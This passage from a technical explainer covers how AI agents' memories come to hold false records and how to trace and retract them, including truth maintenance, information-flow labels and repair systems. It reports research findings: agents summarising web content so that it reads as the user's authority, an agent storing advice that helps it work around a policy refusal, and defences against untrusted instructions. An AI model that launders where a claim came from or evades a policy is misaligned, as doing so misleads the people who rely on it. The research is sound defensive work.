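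Marking records with their source changed behaviour unpredictably, cutting one model's copy rate from 80% to 22% but raising another's from 31% to 58%. In a test that varied how well the marks matched the truth, memory stores had the fewest false records when the marks matched, more when they were scrambled, and the most when they were misleading. A model can't tell from a mark such as "written by the agent" whether a record is true, because the agent writes both true and false records. The mark may still help a person trace where a record came from.

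The last row of the table limits how far the other results apply. Most real systems rank records by their similarity to the query, often using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). In this experiment, with two models, ranking by similarity returned the same eight records at nearly every step, so the store moved further towards whatever it began as. The ranking couldn't favour the truth, because the query contained the question but not the answer. The 1/8 threshold therefore applies to random retrieval, with one new record per step and no deletions. The experiments also used one question per store, and no one has measured how often real agents' stores behave this way.

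When records are retrieved at random, asking the same question again can reveal that a store contains conflicting records. When 90% of the records in a store were false, four models answered correctly 13% to 23% of the time after one retrieval. But for 63% to 75% of the questions, at least one of eight retrievals led to the right answer. A ranking that always returns the same records would hide the conflict.

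### Lessons that endorse a mistake

Agents also store advice about how to do a task, and they can save a mistake as advice. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, call this the self-confirmation trap. In their example, an airline's rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. When the agent tries it and the system refuses, the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, and saves advice to reorder them and try again. The false reflections in ALFWorld described earlier mostly misled later attempts at the same task, but this advice could affect any customer who wants to change a reservation.

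The team's remedy separates three jobs that a single agent usually does alone:

1. **Execution:** two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. **Distillation:** a third model compares the four runs and proposes lessons.
3. **Review:** the two models that did the task check each lesson against the evidence, and the harness stores it only if both approve.

Human annotators judged the lessons from a set of retail customer-service tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. They found that 22% of the stored lessons endorsed a mistake when a single agent reflected on its own run, 11% when one model made four attempts and compared them, and 5% with the three separate jobs.

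In a fixed pool of proposed lessons, 80% of them correct, the review stage rejected 88% of the wrong lessons but also 18% of the correct ones. Building the memory took 1.85 times as many tokens as having one agent reflect on its own work.

Zhu and colleagues then measured the effect of a stored false lesson. They picked new tasks for which the search returned a lesson that people had confirmed was false, and ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions.

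| What the team did with the false lesson | Agent repeated the mistake | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Left it in place | 50% | 40% |
| Removed it | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected it | 20% | 65% |

Removing the lesson helped, but the agent still made the same mistake in 30% of runs, probably because the model was already prone to it. The shop's agent might likewise misread the column again after a restart, so the owner should replace the euro memory with one that gives the correct unit instead of only deleting it.

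Review works less well when the reviewers share a misunderstanding. They don't rerun the task, so if all four runs took 1999 to mean €1,999, the evidence may contain nothing that contradicts the lesson. One run that opened a receipt would be enough to expose the error. The team also froze the memory before testing, so the experiments don't show whether review stops errors from accumulating over months of use.

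### Keeping the runs and discarding the rules

Wang and colleagues propose a design, Anti-Persistence, that stores the raw record of each run and whether it succeeded, but no rules. For a new task, the agent retrieves similar runs and either reads them directly or uses them to write guidance, which the harness discards when the task ends.

The team compared Anti-Persistence with other designs on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (school science experiments in a text game), using three open models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks before the team tested it on separate tasks. Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9% success, compared with 53.5% for storing only raw runs, 49.0% for storing only rules, and 49.3% for storing both.

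In a more direct test, the agent wrote the same kinds of guidance, and the harness either discarded it or kept it for later tasks.

| Model and tasks | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding old guidance worked better every time, but this may not be because it stopped errors from reproducing. Even accurate guidance can be unsuitable for a new task, and the team didn't plant errors and count the later errors that resulted.

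Because the design keeps the raw runs, an undetected mistake can still pass from an old run into new guidance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The shop's migration would be stored as a success because it finished without reporting an error, and the agent imitates successful runs. When the owner discovers the error, someone has to relabel the run as "failed" or remove it. The agent could then use a relabeled run as a warning, but only if someone also records what was wrong.

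### Whether memory does more good than harm

Memory usually helps, so an occasional false record may be acceptable. On average, every memory design that Wang and colleagues tested beat an agent with no memory, which solved about 41% of the tasks. But with Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, an agent using ExpeL, an earlier method that stores general lessons, solved 7.2% of tasks, compared with 29.3% for an agent with no memory.

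The quality of the records also matters. On new customer-service tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that lessons from unreviewed self-reflection raised average success only from 76.4% to 76.5%, while lessons from their three-stage method raised it to 85.1%.

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) built 231 web-browsing tasks, typically 15 steps long, each with a helpful memory and a plausible but wrong one. When agents could see the memory at every step, the helpful version raised success rates by 25 to 31 percentage points across four models, and the wrong version lowered them by 9.5 to 26 points. The largest drop was in Gemini 3 Flash, which performed best of the four without memory. On a separate set of tasks, typically three steps long, wrong memories did no consistent harm.

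The wrong memory's location made almost no difference for the three open models tested. The harness put it either in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or at the bottom of each page description.

| Model | Loss with memory in the system prompt | Loss with memory below the page |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.2 points | 20.8 points |
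| Gemma 4 26B | 10.8 points | 10.4 points |

A harness therefore can't reliably make a false memory safe by presenting it as ordinary information instead of an instruction. For Qwen3.5-27B, a warning to verify the memory before acting reduced the harm by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the gain from helpful memories by 11 points. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the memories and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Because the tested agents wrote none of them, *The Compliance Trap* is evidence of propagation but not of reproduction.

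Correct experience can eventually dilute an error, but this is not guaranteed. It happened in most of the runs about real capitals, which began 10% false. However, 10 of 20 Gemma runs with invented facts also began 10% false and ended mostly false.

Dilution also requires correct records about the same question. If the shop's memory store has only one memory about the unit of the old amounts, and it's false, a search about amounts will probably return it, no matter how many accurate memories the store holds about customers and deliveries. A session that checks the unit against a receipt and saves the result would at least add a correct record that the search could return.

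## Recording what each belief rests on

To completely withdraw the false memory about euros, the shop's owner needs to know which other records rest on it. There are three ways to describe what a record rests on, and they can lead to opposite decisions about the same record.

Suppose that at step 22 the agent also noted that the buyer of the €19.99 order is a business. It had two reasons. The agent had misread the amount, 1999, as €1,999, and the shop accepts orders above €1,000 only from businesses. The customer's record also contains a VAT number, which the shop collects only from businesses. The reason based on the amount is wrong, but the VAT number is enough to establish that the buyer is a business.

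### Origin, taint and support

A statement's origin is who or what produced it, when, and from which earlier text. Taint is a mark showing that a suspect source may have influenced the statement. Its support is the evidence that would justify it to someone who took no part in the run.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do. It draws similar distinctions and gives a test for each.

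| Relation | Test | Result for the business customer |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Is the statement a copy, summary or other reworking of an earlier text? | The agent inferred it from an order and a customer record |
| Influence | Would the agent have acted differently without the earlier text? | Perhaps, so the statement is tainted |
| Support | Does the earlier text, taken as true, justify the statement? | The VAT number does, so the statement stands |

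Taint condemns the note about the customer, because the agent wrote it with the misreading in its context. Support keeps it.

Knowing where a record came from isn't enough to tell whether it is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a memory system that gives each record a trust level based on the channel it arrived through, such as a user's message or a web page, but notes that an untrusted record may be accurate and a trusted one wrong. The shop's agent got its false belief from the shop's own database. In the experiments with invented facts, marking records with their source didn't reliably help models tell true from false.

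### Justifications that can fail

*Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that records the justifications for another program's beliefs and uses them to update those beliefs when someone withdraws a hypothesis. Doyle published the best-known version in 1979.

In this design, each statement is a node with one of two labels. IN means that the program currently believes the statement, and OUT means that it has no accepted reason to. A justification for a statement $c$ has the form

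$$\langle I \mid O \rightarrow c \rangle$$

A justification is valid when every node in its in-list $I$ is IN and every node in its out-list $O$ is OUT. A statement is IN if it has at least one valid justification. The out-list allows a belief to hold by default until evidence against it appears. A premise has a justification with two empty lists, which is always valid.

Here are some of the shop agent's beliefs before and after the owner says that the amounts are in cents:

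| Belief | What justifies it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W$: the column contains whole numbers | Premise | IN | IN |
| $C$: the amounts are in cents | Nothing, until the owner says so | OUT | IN |
| $E$: the amounts are in euros | $W$ is IN and $C$ is OUT | IN | OUT |
| $T$: unpaid orders total €240,000 | $E$ is IN | IN | OUT |
| $V$: the customer's record has a VAT number | Premise | IN | IN |
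| $B$: the buyer is a business | $E$ is IN; separately, $V$ is IN | IN | IN |

The owner's statement makes $C$ a premise, so $E$ loses its only valid justification and goes OUT. The system then checks whatever depended on $E$. The total $T$ goes OUT too, but the business customer stays IN because of the VAT number. The system never examines the customer matches, since no justification links them to $E$. It deletes nothing, so if the owner withdrew the statement as mistaken, $E$ and $T$ would return to IN without anyone working them out again.

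Taint and support combine their inputs differently. Write 1 for a sound item and 0 for a suspect or withdrawn one, and leave out-lists aside. If $P_c$ is everything that may have influenced $c$, and $J$ stands for the in-list of each of its justifications in turn, then

$$\text{clean}(c) = \min_{p \in P_c} \text{clean}(p), \qquad \text{stands}(c) = \max_{J}\, \min_{p \in J} \text{stands}(p)$$

For the business customer, the misreading counts as 0 and the VAT number as 1. The taint rule gives min(0, 1) = 0, and the support rule gives max(0, 1) = 1.

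In Doyle's system, beliefs can't justify each other in a circle, because each needs a chain of reasons that starts from premises. Suppose the agent's only reason for believing "amounts are in euros" is a line in its plan, and the only reason for that line is the belief. The system would mark both OUT. But if the agent rereads the plan and the harness logs the line as a new observation, the line becomes a premise, and the false belief stays IN.

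### Listing the assumptions behind a belief

Doyle's labels describe one set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-Based TMS*, proposed labeling each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. A label omits any set that leads to a contradiction or that contains a smaller set that is enough to support the belief.

Let $E$ again be the assumption that the amounts are in euros. Let $V$ now be the assumption that the VAT number is genuine, and $U$ the assumption that the agent's list of unpaid orders is complete.

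| Belief | Label | Label after the owner rules out $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| The script must multiply by 100 | $\{E\}$ | Empty |
| Unpaid orders total €240,000 | $\{E, U\}$ | Empty |
| The buyer is a business | $\{E\}$ and $\{V\}$ | $\{V\}$ |

The last label doesn't include $\{E, V\}$, because either assumption is enough on its own. When the owner rules out $E$, the system removes every set that contains it, and a belief whose label is then empty no longer holds under any assumptions.

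This suits a repair in which the owner suspects several assumptions but hasn't confirmed which is false, because the labels show which beliefs would survive without each one. However, twenty assumptions can form more than a million combinations, and labels can grow too large to manage even though they list only the smallest sufficient sets.

### Minimal change and explicit beliefs

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) studied the more general question of what a rational agent should give up when it has to abandon a belief. Their theory, called AGM after their initials, is built on minimal change, the principle that the agent should give up no more than it must.

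AGM applies to everything that follows logically from what the agent believes. A belief base, by contrast, contains only the beliefs the agent holds explicitly. The difference matters when two bases have the same consequences. With $E$ for "amounts are in euros" and $B$ for "the buyer is a business", compare

$$\{E,\ B\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{E,\ E \rightarrow B\}$$

The two bases have the same consequences, including $E$ and $B$. But removing $E$ leaves $B$ in the first base and only the rule that $B$ would follow from $E$ in the second. Because AGM works from the full set of consequences, which is the same for both bases, it needs further information to decide whether $B$ survives, such as a ranking of beliefs by how readily the agent would give them up.

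An agent's long-term memory resembles a belief base, except that its explicit records include conclusions. If the shop's agent saves "unpaid orders total €240,000" as an ordinary record, deleting the record about euros leaves the total in place, as though the agent had observed it directly. The harness therefore has to mark derived records as derived and list what they came from.

In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to language models and describe their system as truth maintenance for memories written in ordinary language. But in their tests, the benchmark supplied the links between existing records. They leave the difficult part, building such links from raw text, to future work.

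### Why one conversation taints everything after the error

In a classical system, beliefs are separate items, and the program that draws a conclusion also reports its premises. A language model's context is continuous text, in which one sentence may mix an observation with a guess, and the model may output a conclusion without giving reasons.

Even when a model lists its reasons for a belief, the list may be incomplete. A conventional program can list every input to a calculation, but a model computes each token from all the text before it, so any earlier statement may have contributed, including ones missing from its list.

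Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, deals with this uncertainty by attaching a label to every piece of data and combining labels whenever data mix. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use it in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. In its simplest form, a label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and mixing the two gives "untrusted". With $\ell$ for a label and $\sqcup$ for combining labels, the model's decision $u_t$ gets the combined label of everything in its context $c_t$:

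$$\ell(u_t) = \bigsqcup_{x \in c_t} \ell(x)$$

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that for now a harness can only assume that a language model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. The paper calls tracking labels through the model more precisely an open problem.

In the shop's run, the misreading stays in the context, so this rule taints every decision from step 9 to step 50. The marked region begins with the conclusion at step 8, so discarding the region has the same effect on the agent's records as rewinding to step 7. *APPA* (2026) also labels agents' data, and its labels can only stay the same or become stricter within one line of work.

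The rule marks the customer matches and even the VAT number, because FIDES gives a tool's result the label of the call that requested it, and the agent requested the customer's record with the misreading in its context. The misreading did not change the record itself, so the owner could clear it by looking it up again independently.

Marked material doesn't have to be deleted, and checking it may take less work. The broad mark is useful because self-conditioning can cause mistakes even in work that has no logical connection to the original error.

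### Isolated calls and what they cost

A harness can narrow the marked region by keeping some text out of the main context. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents in which each conversation carries the combined label of its messages. A program can fork a conversation, use the copy for one question, then return to the original with its old label. It can also clear a conversation and start again. If the shop's agent had read the column in a fork and stored only the answer in a separate variable, the misreading would not have been in its context when it matched the customers.

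FIDES puts untrusted results in variables and shows the main model only their names. When the agent needs information from a variable, a separate model call with no access to tools can read it and put the answer in another variable. CaMeL, an earlier design, also uses two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one turns the user's request into a program without seeing untrusted data, and the other extracts values from that data. An interpreter runs the program, records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks them before any tool call.

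In the shop, an isolated call could read the column and store "euros" in a variable called `unit`. The conversion script would take `unit` as an input, but the customer matching wouldn't. At step 50, the owner could trace the variable to the script, the loaded rows and the email, and the matches would be unaffected.

These systems were built for security, where people decide in advance which sources to distrust. Nobody suspected the agent's reading of the column until step 50. A harness built for repair would have to isolate such readings routinely, and its labels would need to identify each source, not just mark it "trusted" or "untrusted". FIDES's framework allows labels that are sets and combine by union, so a label could list the steps that contributed to a value. The owner could then search for every label containing step 8.

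Some exceptions that are reasonable in security would also be unsafe here. Costa and colleagues allow a policy to accept a yes-or-no answer taken from untrusted data, because one bit is unlikely to carry a hidden instruction. But the choice between euros and cents is also one bit, and getting it wrong caused all the damage in the shop.

Labels can also miss decisions not to act. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a changed variable only when the program takes the branch that changes it. Suppose a program sets `multiply` to "yes", then changes it to "no" if the amounts are in cents. Because of the misreading, the program never makes the change, so `multiply` stays "yes" and has no mark, even though the misreading determined its value.

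Isolation also makes the agent's work harder. Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications, and measured the share it completed when nobody was attacking it. "Checks" here means the harness blocked actions that broke its security rules.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES without checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
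| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |

The columns without checks are more relevant to repair, because a harness can record labels for later use without blocking anything. In those columns, isolation reduced performance by about 24 percentage points. GPT-4o often confused variable names, and o1, a stronger model, did better with FIDES, so the reduction is probably smaller with current models. Performance also depends heavily on the design. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's checks halves its success on the banking tasks, whereas their own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL without them.

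### Links that are missing or wrong

To keep sound work done in a tainted context, the harness needs links between particular statements. Wang and colleagues' survey classifies these links by origin. The harness can log some directly, such as which texts it gave the model at each step. A person or program can infer others afterwards. The agent can also state its own reasons, but Wang and colleagues consider links of this kind the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

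More detailed logs don't solve this problem. A log may show that the model received ten passages, but not which of them changed its answer. To find out, someone has to remove a passage and run the step again. But in the business customer example, the agent would probably reach the same conclusion from either the misreading or the VAT number alone, so removing one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

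*GIF* (2026) avoids reruns by estimating how strongly small changes to each part of the input would shift the model's output. In Costa and colleagues' approach, the harness identifies the messages that seem to have influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from those messages alone. The new reply can safely have a narrower label because the model never saw the other messages. It would still be affected by the error if the misreading was among the messages kept.

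Wrong links have different effects depending on the kind of mistake:

| Mistake in the links | Effect in the shop |
|---|---|
| No link from the euro belief to the estimate | The owner withdraws the belief, but the €240,000 stays |
| A false link from the euro belief to the customer matches | The owner withdraws sound work |
| No link from the VAT number to the business customer | The owner withdraws a true conclusion that had other support |

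Only the missing link to the estimate leaves an error in use. The other two mistakes waste work, which the agent can usually redo.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, attach a weight between 0 and 1 to each link between memories, as an estimate of how much an earlier record influenced a later one. Their system numbers trust so that a higher value is worse. A new record $c$ gets the worst value among the parents $p$ whose link weight $w$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

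$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a link above the threshold and 0 for any other, so distrust passes down a chain of any length if every link is above the threshold. Ouyang and Hou compare three ways of setting the weights: giving every retrieved record full weight, having a second model judge each record's influence, and measuring the model's attention to each record. Giving every record full weight misses the fewest links but wrongly marks the most records.

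A link whose weight is below the threshold breaks the chain. Ouyang and Hou tested weights that begin at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each further link. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so a harness with a threshold of 0.3 would ignore it. By default, a record with no link above the threshold counts as trusted. A harness can reverse this default, but this causes more false alarms. A script set these weights, so the test shows how the rule behaves but not how accurately a model would judge the links.

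Even with perfect weights, MemLineage tracks whether a conclusion is tainted, not whether it has support. If the conclusion that the customer is a business had strong links to both the false belief and the VAT number, the rule would take the less trusted of the two and mark the conclusion as untrusted.

### How a summary loses the origin of its contents

A summary can erase the information that all these methods need. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent condenses a web page's suggestion into a memory that presents it as the user's habit. The memory contains nothing suspicious, so a filter that reads its text has little to detect.

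Xu and colleagues had six small open models write memories from scenarios based on AgentDojo. Between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as something with more authority, such as the user's history. The instructions asked for helpful memories and didn't mention tracking sources, so the rates may be lower with instructions that do. Still, many ordinary summarising prompts probably don't mention sources either.

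Their remedy is for the harness to store each memory's source, trust level and history of changes in fields that are separate from the model's text and that the model can't edit. A claim in a summary can have no more authority than the least trusted source behind it, unless the system has recorded an approval that covers it. The limit applies to each claim separately, so a doubtful claim need not lower the authority of a sound one in the same summary. In tests, this blocked every unauthorised high-risk action, provided the fields were accurate and complete.

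Adding the fields later is much less reliable. Xu and colleagues found that it didn't work to check for sources after an ordinary summary had removed them. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports a proof by Louck that once rewriting has hidden an untrusted origin, no defence based on a memory's content or lineage is sound. The harness therefore has to attach the origin when it writes the record.

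In the shop, a limit based on sources would stop a summary from turning the agent's guess into the owner's word. It wouldn't expose the guess as wrong, because the rows behind it were accurate. The memory from step 33 would need fields such as these:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | The old shop system stores amounts in euros |
| Origin | The agent's inference at step 8, from rows in the "amount" column |
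| Possible influences | Everything in the context at step 33 |
| Support | The amounts are whole numbers |
| Confirmed by | Nobody |

An agent that loaded this record in a later session could see that the belief rested only on whole numbers, and could check a receipt before multiplying anything by 100.

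## Withdrawing a false record and everything derived from it

Suppose the harness recorded what each of the agent's records came from, and the shop's owner has identified "the old shop system stores amounts in euros" as false. The owner can then withdraw that record along with everything built on it, which is called cascading retraction. It starts from a set of false records $F$, the roots, and follows the recorded links forward. The cascade is everything the harness can reach this way, and the descendants are the cascade without its roots:

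$$C(F) = \text{Reach}(F), \qquad D(F) = C(F) \setminus F$$

In the shop, the descendants include the conversion script, the estimate of €240,000 and the note that one buyer is a business. The customer matches aren't descendants as long as the links connect particular statements rather than whole contexts.

A withdrawn record can stay in the event log, but no later step should be able to load it. Some memory systems don't block even the original false record. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five systems a revoked company policy and its replacement, then had agents ask ordinary questions about the subject. No system enforced the revocation in every case. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the revoked one above the current one in every scenario, though one of these systems returned both only under a non-default setting. The agents then took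 the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Marking a record as withdrawn therefore works only if the harness checks the mark at every read.

### How MemoRepair works

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, set out a procedure for withdrawing a cascade and putting back what the agent can still justify. It has five steps:

1. Find the cascade. The store contains influence links, which run from a record to whatever the agent produced from it, and semantic links, which help with searching. MemoRepair follows only the influence links. It would reach the shop's script, which never mentions euros, and leave alone an accurate memory about delivery charges in euros.
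2. Withdraw the whole cascade before repairing any of it.
3. Choose a method for each descendant. The system recomputes a cached result by running the same calculation again. It regenerates a summary or a procedure from evidence that is still valid. If too little valid evidence remains, it removes the record for good.
4. Select the repairs that are worth their cost.
5. Carry out those repairs in order of dependency, and republish each new version only if it passes validation and every repaired record it needs has passed too. Anything that fails stays withdrawn, along with whatever depends on it.

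There is also a method for skills stored in a model's weights, which retrains the weights to suppress the withdrawn information.

The owner's correction, "amounts are in cents", counts as valid evidence in step 3.

The order of steps 2 and 5 matters because another session could open halfway through the repair and run the old script. When Zhao and colleagues left out the early withdrawal, repair took about half as long, but every affected record remained available until the repair finished. With early withdrawal, the agent has to work without those records during the repair, including some that will turn out to be sound. For example, a truth maintenance system would keep the note about the business customer, but MemoRepair would withdraw it and might then regenerate it from the VAT number.

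### Choosing repairs with a minimum cut

Each possible repair $i$ has a value $w_i$ and a cost $c_i$. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the system makes the repair and 0 if it doesn't. With $\lambda$ for the weight given to cost, MemoRepair looks for the selection that maximises

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \qquad \text{with } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

The condition means that the system can't repair a record without also repairing the affected records it needs.

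Suppose the shop's agent had also saved a month-end report script, which reads a cached table of converted amounts, and a written summary of that table. The script, table, and summary are all in the cascade. The scores below use invented values and costs, with $\lambda = 0.3$.

| Record | Value | Cost | Needs | Score on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached table | 1 | 5 | Nothing else in the cascade | 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 |
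| Report script | 5 | 4 | The table | 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8 |
| Summary | 1 | 4 | The table | 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 |

The table isn't worth repairing on its own, but the script needs it, and together they score 3.3, so the system should repair both. Adding the summary would lower the total to 3.1, so the summary stays withdrawn. The answer would change if repair effort carried more weight, because the script and table together score $6 - 9\lambda$, which is negative once $\lambda$ exceeds two thirds.

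With many records, trying every combination would take too long. Zhao and colleagues turn the choice into a minimum-cut problem, which computers can solve exactly and quickly. They model the records as junctions in a network of pipes that runs from a source to a sink. A pipe from the source to the script has capacity 3.8, the script's score. Pipes from the table and the summary to the sink have capacities 0.5 and 0.2, the sizes of their negative scores. Pipes of unlimited capacity run from the script and the summary to the table, because both need it. A cut is a set of pipes whose removal separates the source from the sink. The system finds the cut with the smallest total capacity and repairs the records on the source's side of it.

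Repairing nothing means cutting the script's pipe, which has a capacity of 3.8. Repairing the script and the table means cutting only the table's pipe to the sink, which has a capacity of 0.5. Repairing all three requires a cut of 0.7. The smallest cut is 0.5, so the best choice is again to repair the script and the table. No cut can separate the script from the table it needs, because that would mean cutting a pipe of unlimited capacity.

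The calculation is exact, but someone has to supply the values and costs. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, found no published code for MemoRepair and built a version of its selector from the MemoRepair paper, using estimated values and costs. At $\lambda = 0.3$, this version chose to redo every affected record in all 21 cases for each of two models. The cascades tested were short chains, which give the selector few options.

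### Results on ToolBench and MemoryArena

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records from ToolBench, in which agents call software tools, and MemoryArena, in which agents work over several sessions. The researchers deleted or corrected source records, or changed the tools that the records described. MemoRepair left none of the affected records available to the agent, while six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of them available.

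The zero follows from the procedure's design and is not an empirical discovery. If the harness has recorded every influence link, step 2 withdraws every affected record, and Zhao and colleagues call the result a guarantee of the procedure. A policy that withdrew the cascade and repaired nothing also scored zero. The other systems' high figures are evidence of a gap, though a predictable one, because none of those systems has an operation for withdrawing descendants. The guarantee depends heavily on complete links. When the team dropped 1% of them at random, 17.7% of the affected records stayed available.

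The experiments measure how much the repairs restore. The table gives the ToolBench results, with effort scaled so that attempting every possible repair equals 1.

| Change to the source | Repairable records returned, attempting every repair | Repairable records returned by MemoRepair | Cost of MemoRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| Corrected | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| Tool changed | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |

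MemoRepair recovered 91.1% to 94.3% of what exhaustive repair did, at 0.57 to 0.66 of the cost. A simpler selector that favoured repairs with a high ratio of value to cost returned fewer records in all three cases and cost more. Even exhaustive repair returned less than half of the repairable records. After deletions in MemoryArena it returned only 5.5%, because it could not recalculate most descendants without the deleted source. Supplying the right value leaves much more to rebuild from, which is another reason to replace the euro memory instead of only deleting it.

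The paper also reports a task score, but it comes from a formula, not from agents attempting tasks. The formula deducts a full point for each affected record with no valid replacement and another half point if the old version is still visible. Withdrawing a record scores higher than leaving it in place by definition, so the score can't show whether withdrawal helps an agent in practice.

### MemTX: treating beliefs and actions differently

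*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. An agent's new memory starts as a draft that other agents normally can't see. Before committing it as a belief, the harness checks that the agent is confident enough or the source trusted enough, the memory is in date, it doesn't conflict with an existing one, and nothing it came from has been withdrawn. While drafts are pending, the harness blocks irreversible actions such as refunds and emails.

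The shop's misreading would probably have passed these checks, because it came from the shop's own database and no stored record contradicted it. MemTX's revocation process is more useful for an undetected error. When someone revokes a belief that the system has already committed, the system follows the recorded derivations and treats each descendant according to its type.

| Type of descendant | What MemTX does | Example in the shop |
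|---|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it permanently | The estimate of €240,000 |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until the agent rebuilds it from surviving sources | A summary of the migration |
| Reversible action | Records that someone must compensate for it | The 40,000 loaded rows |
| Irreversible action | Logs it as an effect that has escaped | The email to the accountant |

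Li and colleagues name three limits of MemTX. The repair covers only derivations that the system recorded. Compensation only logs that the rows need removing and doesn't remove them. And MemTX permanently classes each tool as reversible or irreversible, although the reversibility of some actions changes over time. For example, a refund may be easy to cancel until the bank settles it.

To test MemTX, the team wrote 90 cases in which agents share a memory. Sixty contain a trap, such as a false tool result that someone later corrects, and 30 are ordinary tasks that an overcautious system would fail. With four of the five models tested, MemTX completed the most cases, between 81% and 96%. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it completed 75.6%, and a rival method to which the team had added cascading revocation completed 77.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 24 simulated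 refund episodes, MemTX never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, while the eight alternatives did so in 12.5% to 50% of episodes. The team designed the cases and rebuilt most of the rival methods itself, so an independent test might show a smaller advantage.

MemTX also made all the required withdrawals with four models and 96% of them with the fifth. Most methods with no repair mechanism scored 83.3%, but they may have failed all 15 cases that test cascading withdrawal, since passing only the other 75 of the 90 cases would give the same score.

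Switching off the cascade lowered MemTX's task success by about 11 percentage points. Revoking every descendant the same way, regardless of type, made no difference to task success. The tests therefore support following the links but not treating each type separately. Separate treatment also produces a log of actions that need attention, such as the shop's email, but the tests didn't score that.

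In a harder set of 56 cases, two failures came from the longest chains of derived beliefs. MemTX withdrew every record correctly, but the run ended without a new conclusion to replace the old one.

### Three policies for the shop

The owner could delete only the false memory, withdraw all its descendants as well, or withdraw them and rebuild what the evidence supports.

| Record | Delete only the root | Withdraw all descendants | Withdraw and rebuild |
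|---|---|---|---|
| "Amounts are in euros" | Gone | Gone | Now says "cents" |
| Conversion script | Inflates the next load | Unavailable | Loads amounts unchanged, after a test on one order |
| Unpaid orders of €240,000 | Still in use | No figure | About €2,400, recalculated |
| The buyer is a business | Kept | Lost, though true | Restored from the VAT number |
| Record of the email | Kept, with no sign that it's wrong | Lost, so nobody corrects it | Kept and marked as wrong |

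The email shows why a cascade shouldn't treat a record of an action like any other descendant.

Chu compared all three policies on the real hospital records of 13 patients, from which a language model had extracted facts and written summaries. Chu then replaced one pharmacy order with a version that doubled the strength of a drug, and asked for an up-to-date medication list. The table gives the results for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, in that order.

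| What happened to the derived records | Lists with the old strength | Lists with the new strength |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 8 and 8 of 13 | 0 and 0 of 13 |
| Withdrawn | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Withdrawn and rebuilt | 0 and 0 | 9 and 8 |
| None stored; the model reread the documents | 0 and 0 | 13 and 13 |

Withdrawal without rebuilding stopped the error but left the drug off the list, which could also harm a patient. Rebuilding usually restored the drug. In every case where it didn't, the model had received text containing the new strength but still left the drug out. Most of those lists had omitted the same drug before the change, so the fault probably lay in how the model used its memory rather than in the repair.

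### The cost of withdrawing too much

In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) measured both kinds of mistake on a larger store. Claude Sonnet had built a network of 24,381 facts, links and summaries from 300 cancer research abstracts, and journals had since retracted 61 of the papers. Choudhary counted a search as contaminated if its top ten results included an item the model would no longer produce from the remaining papers.

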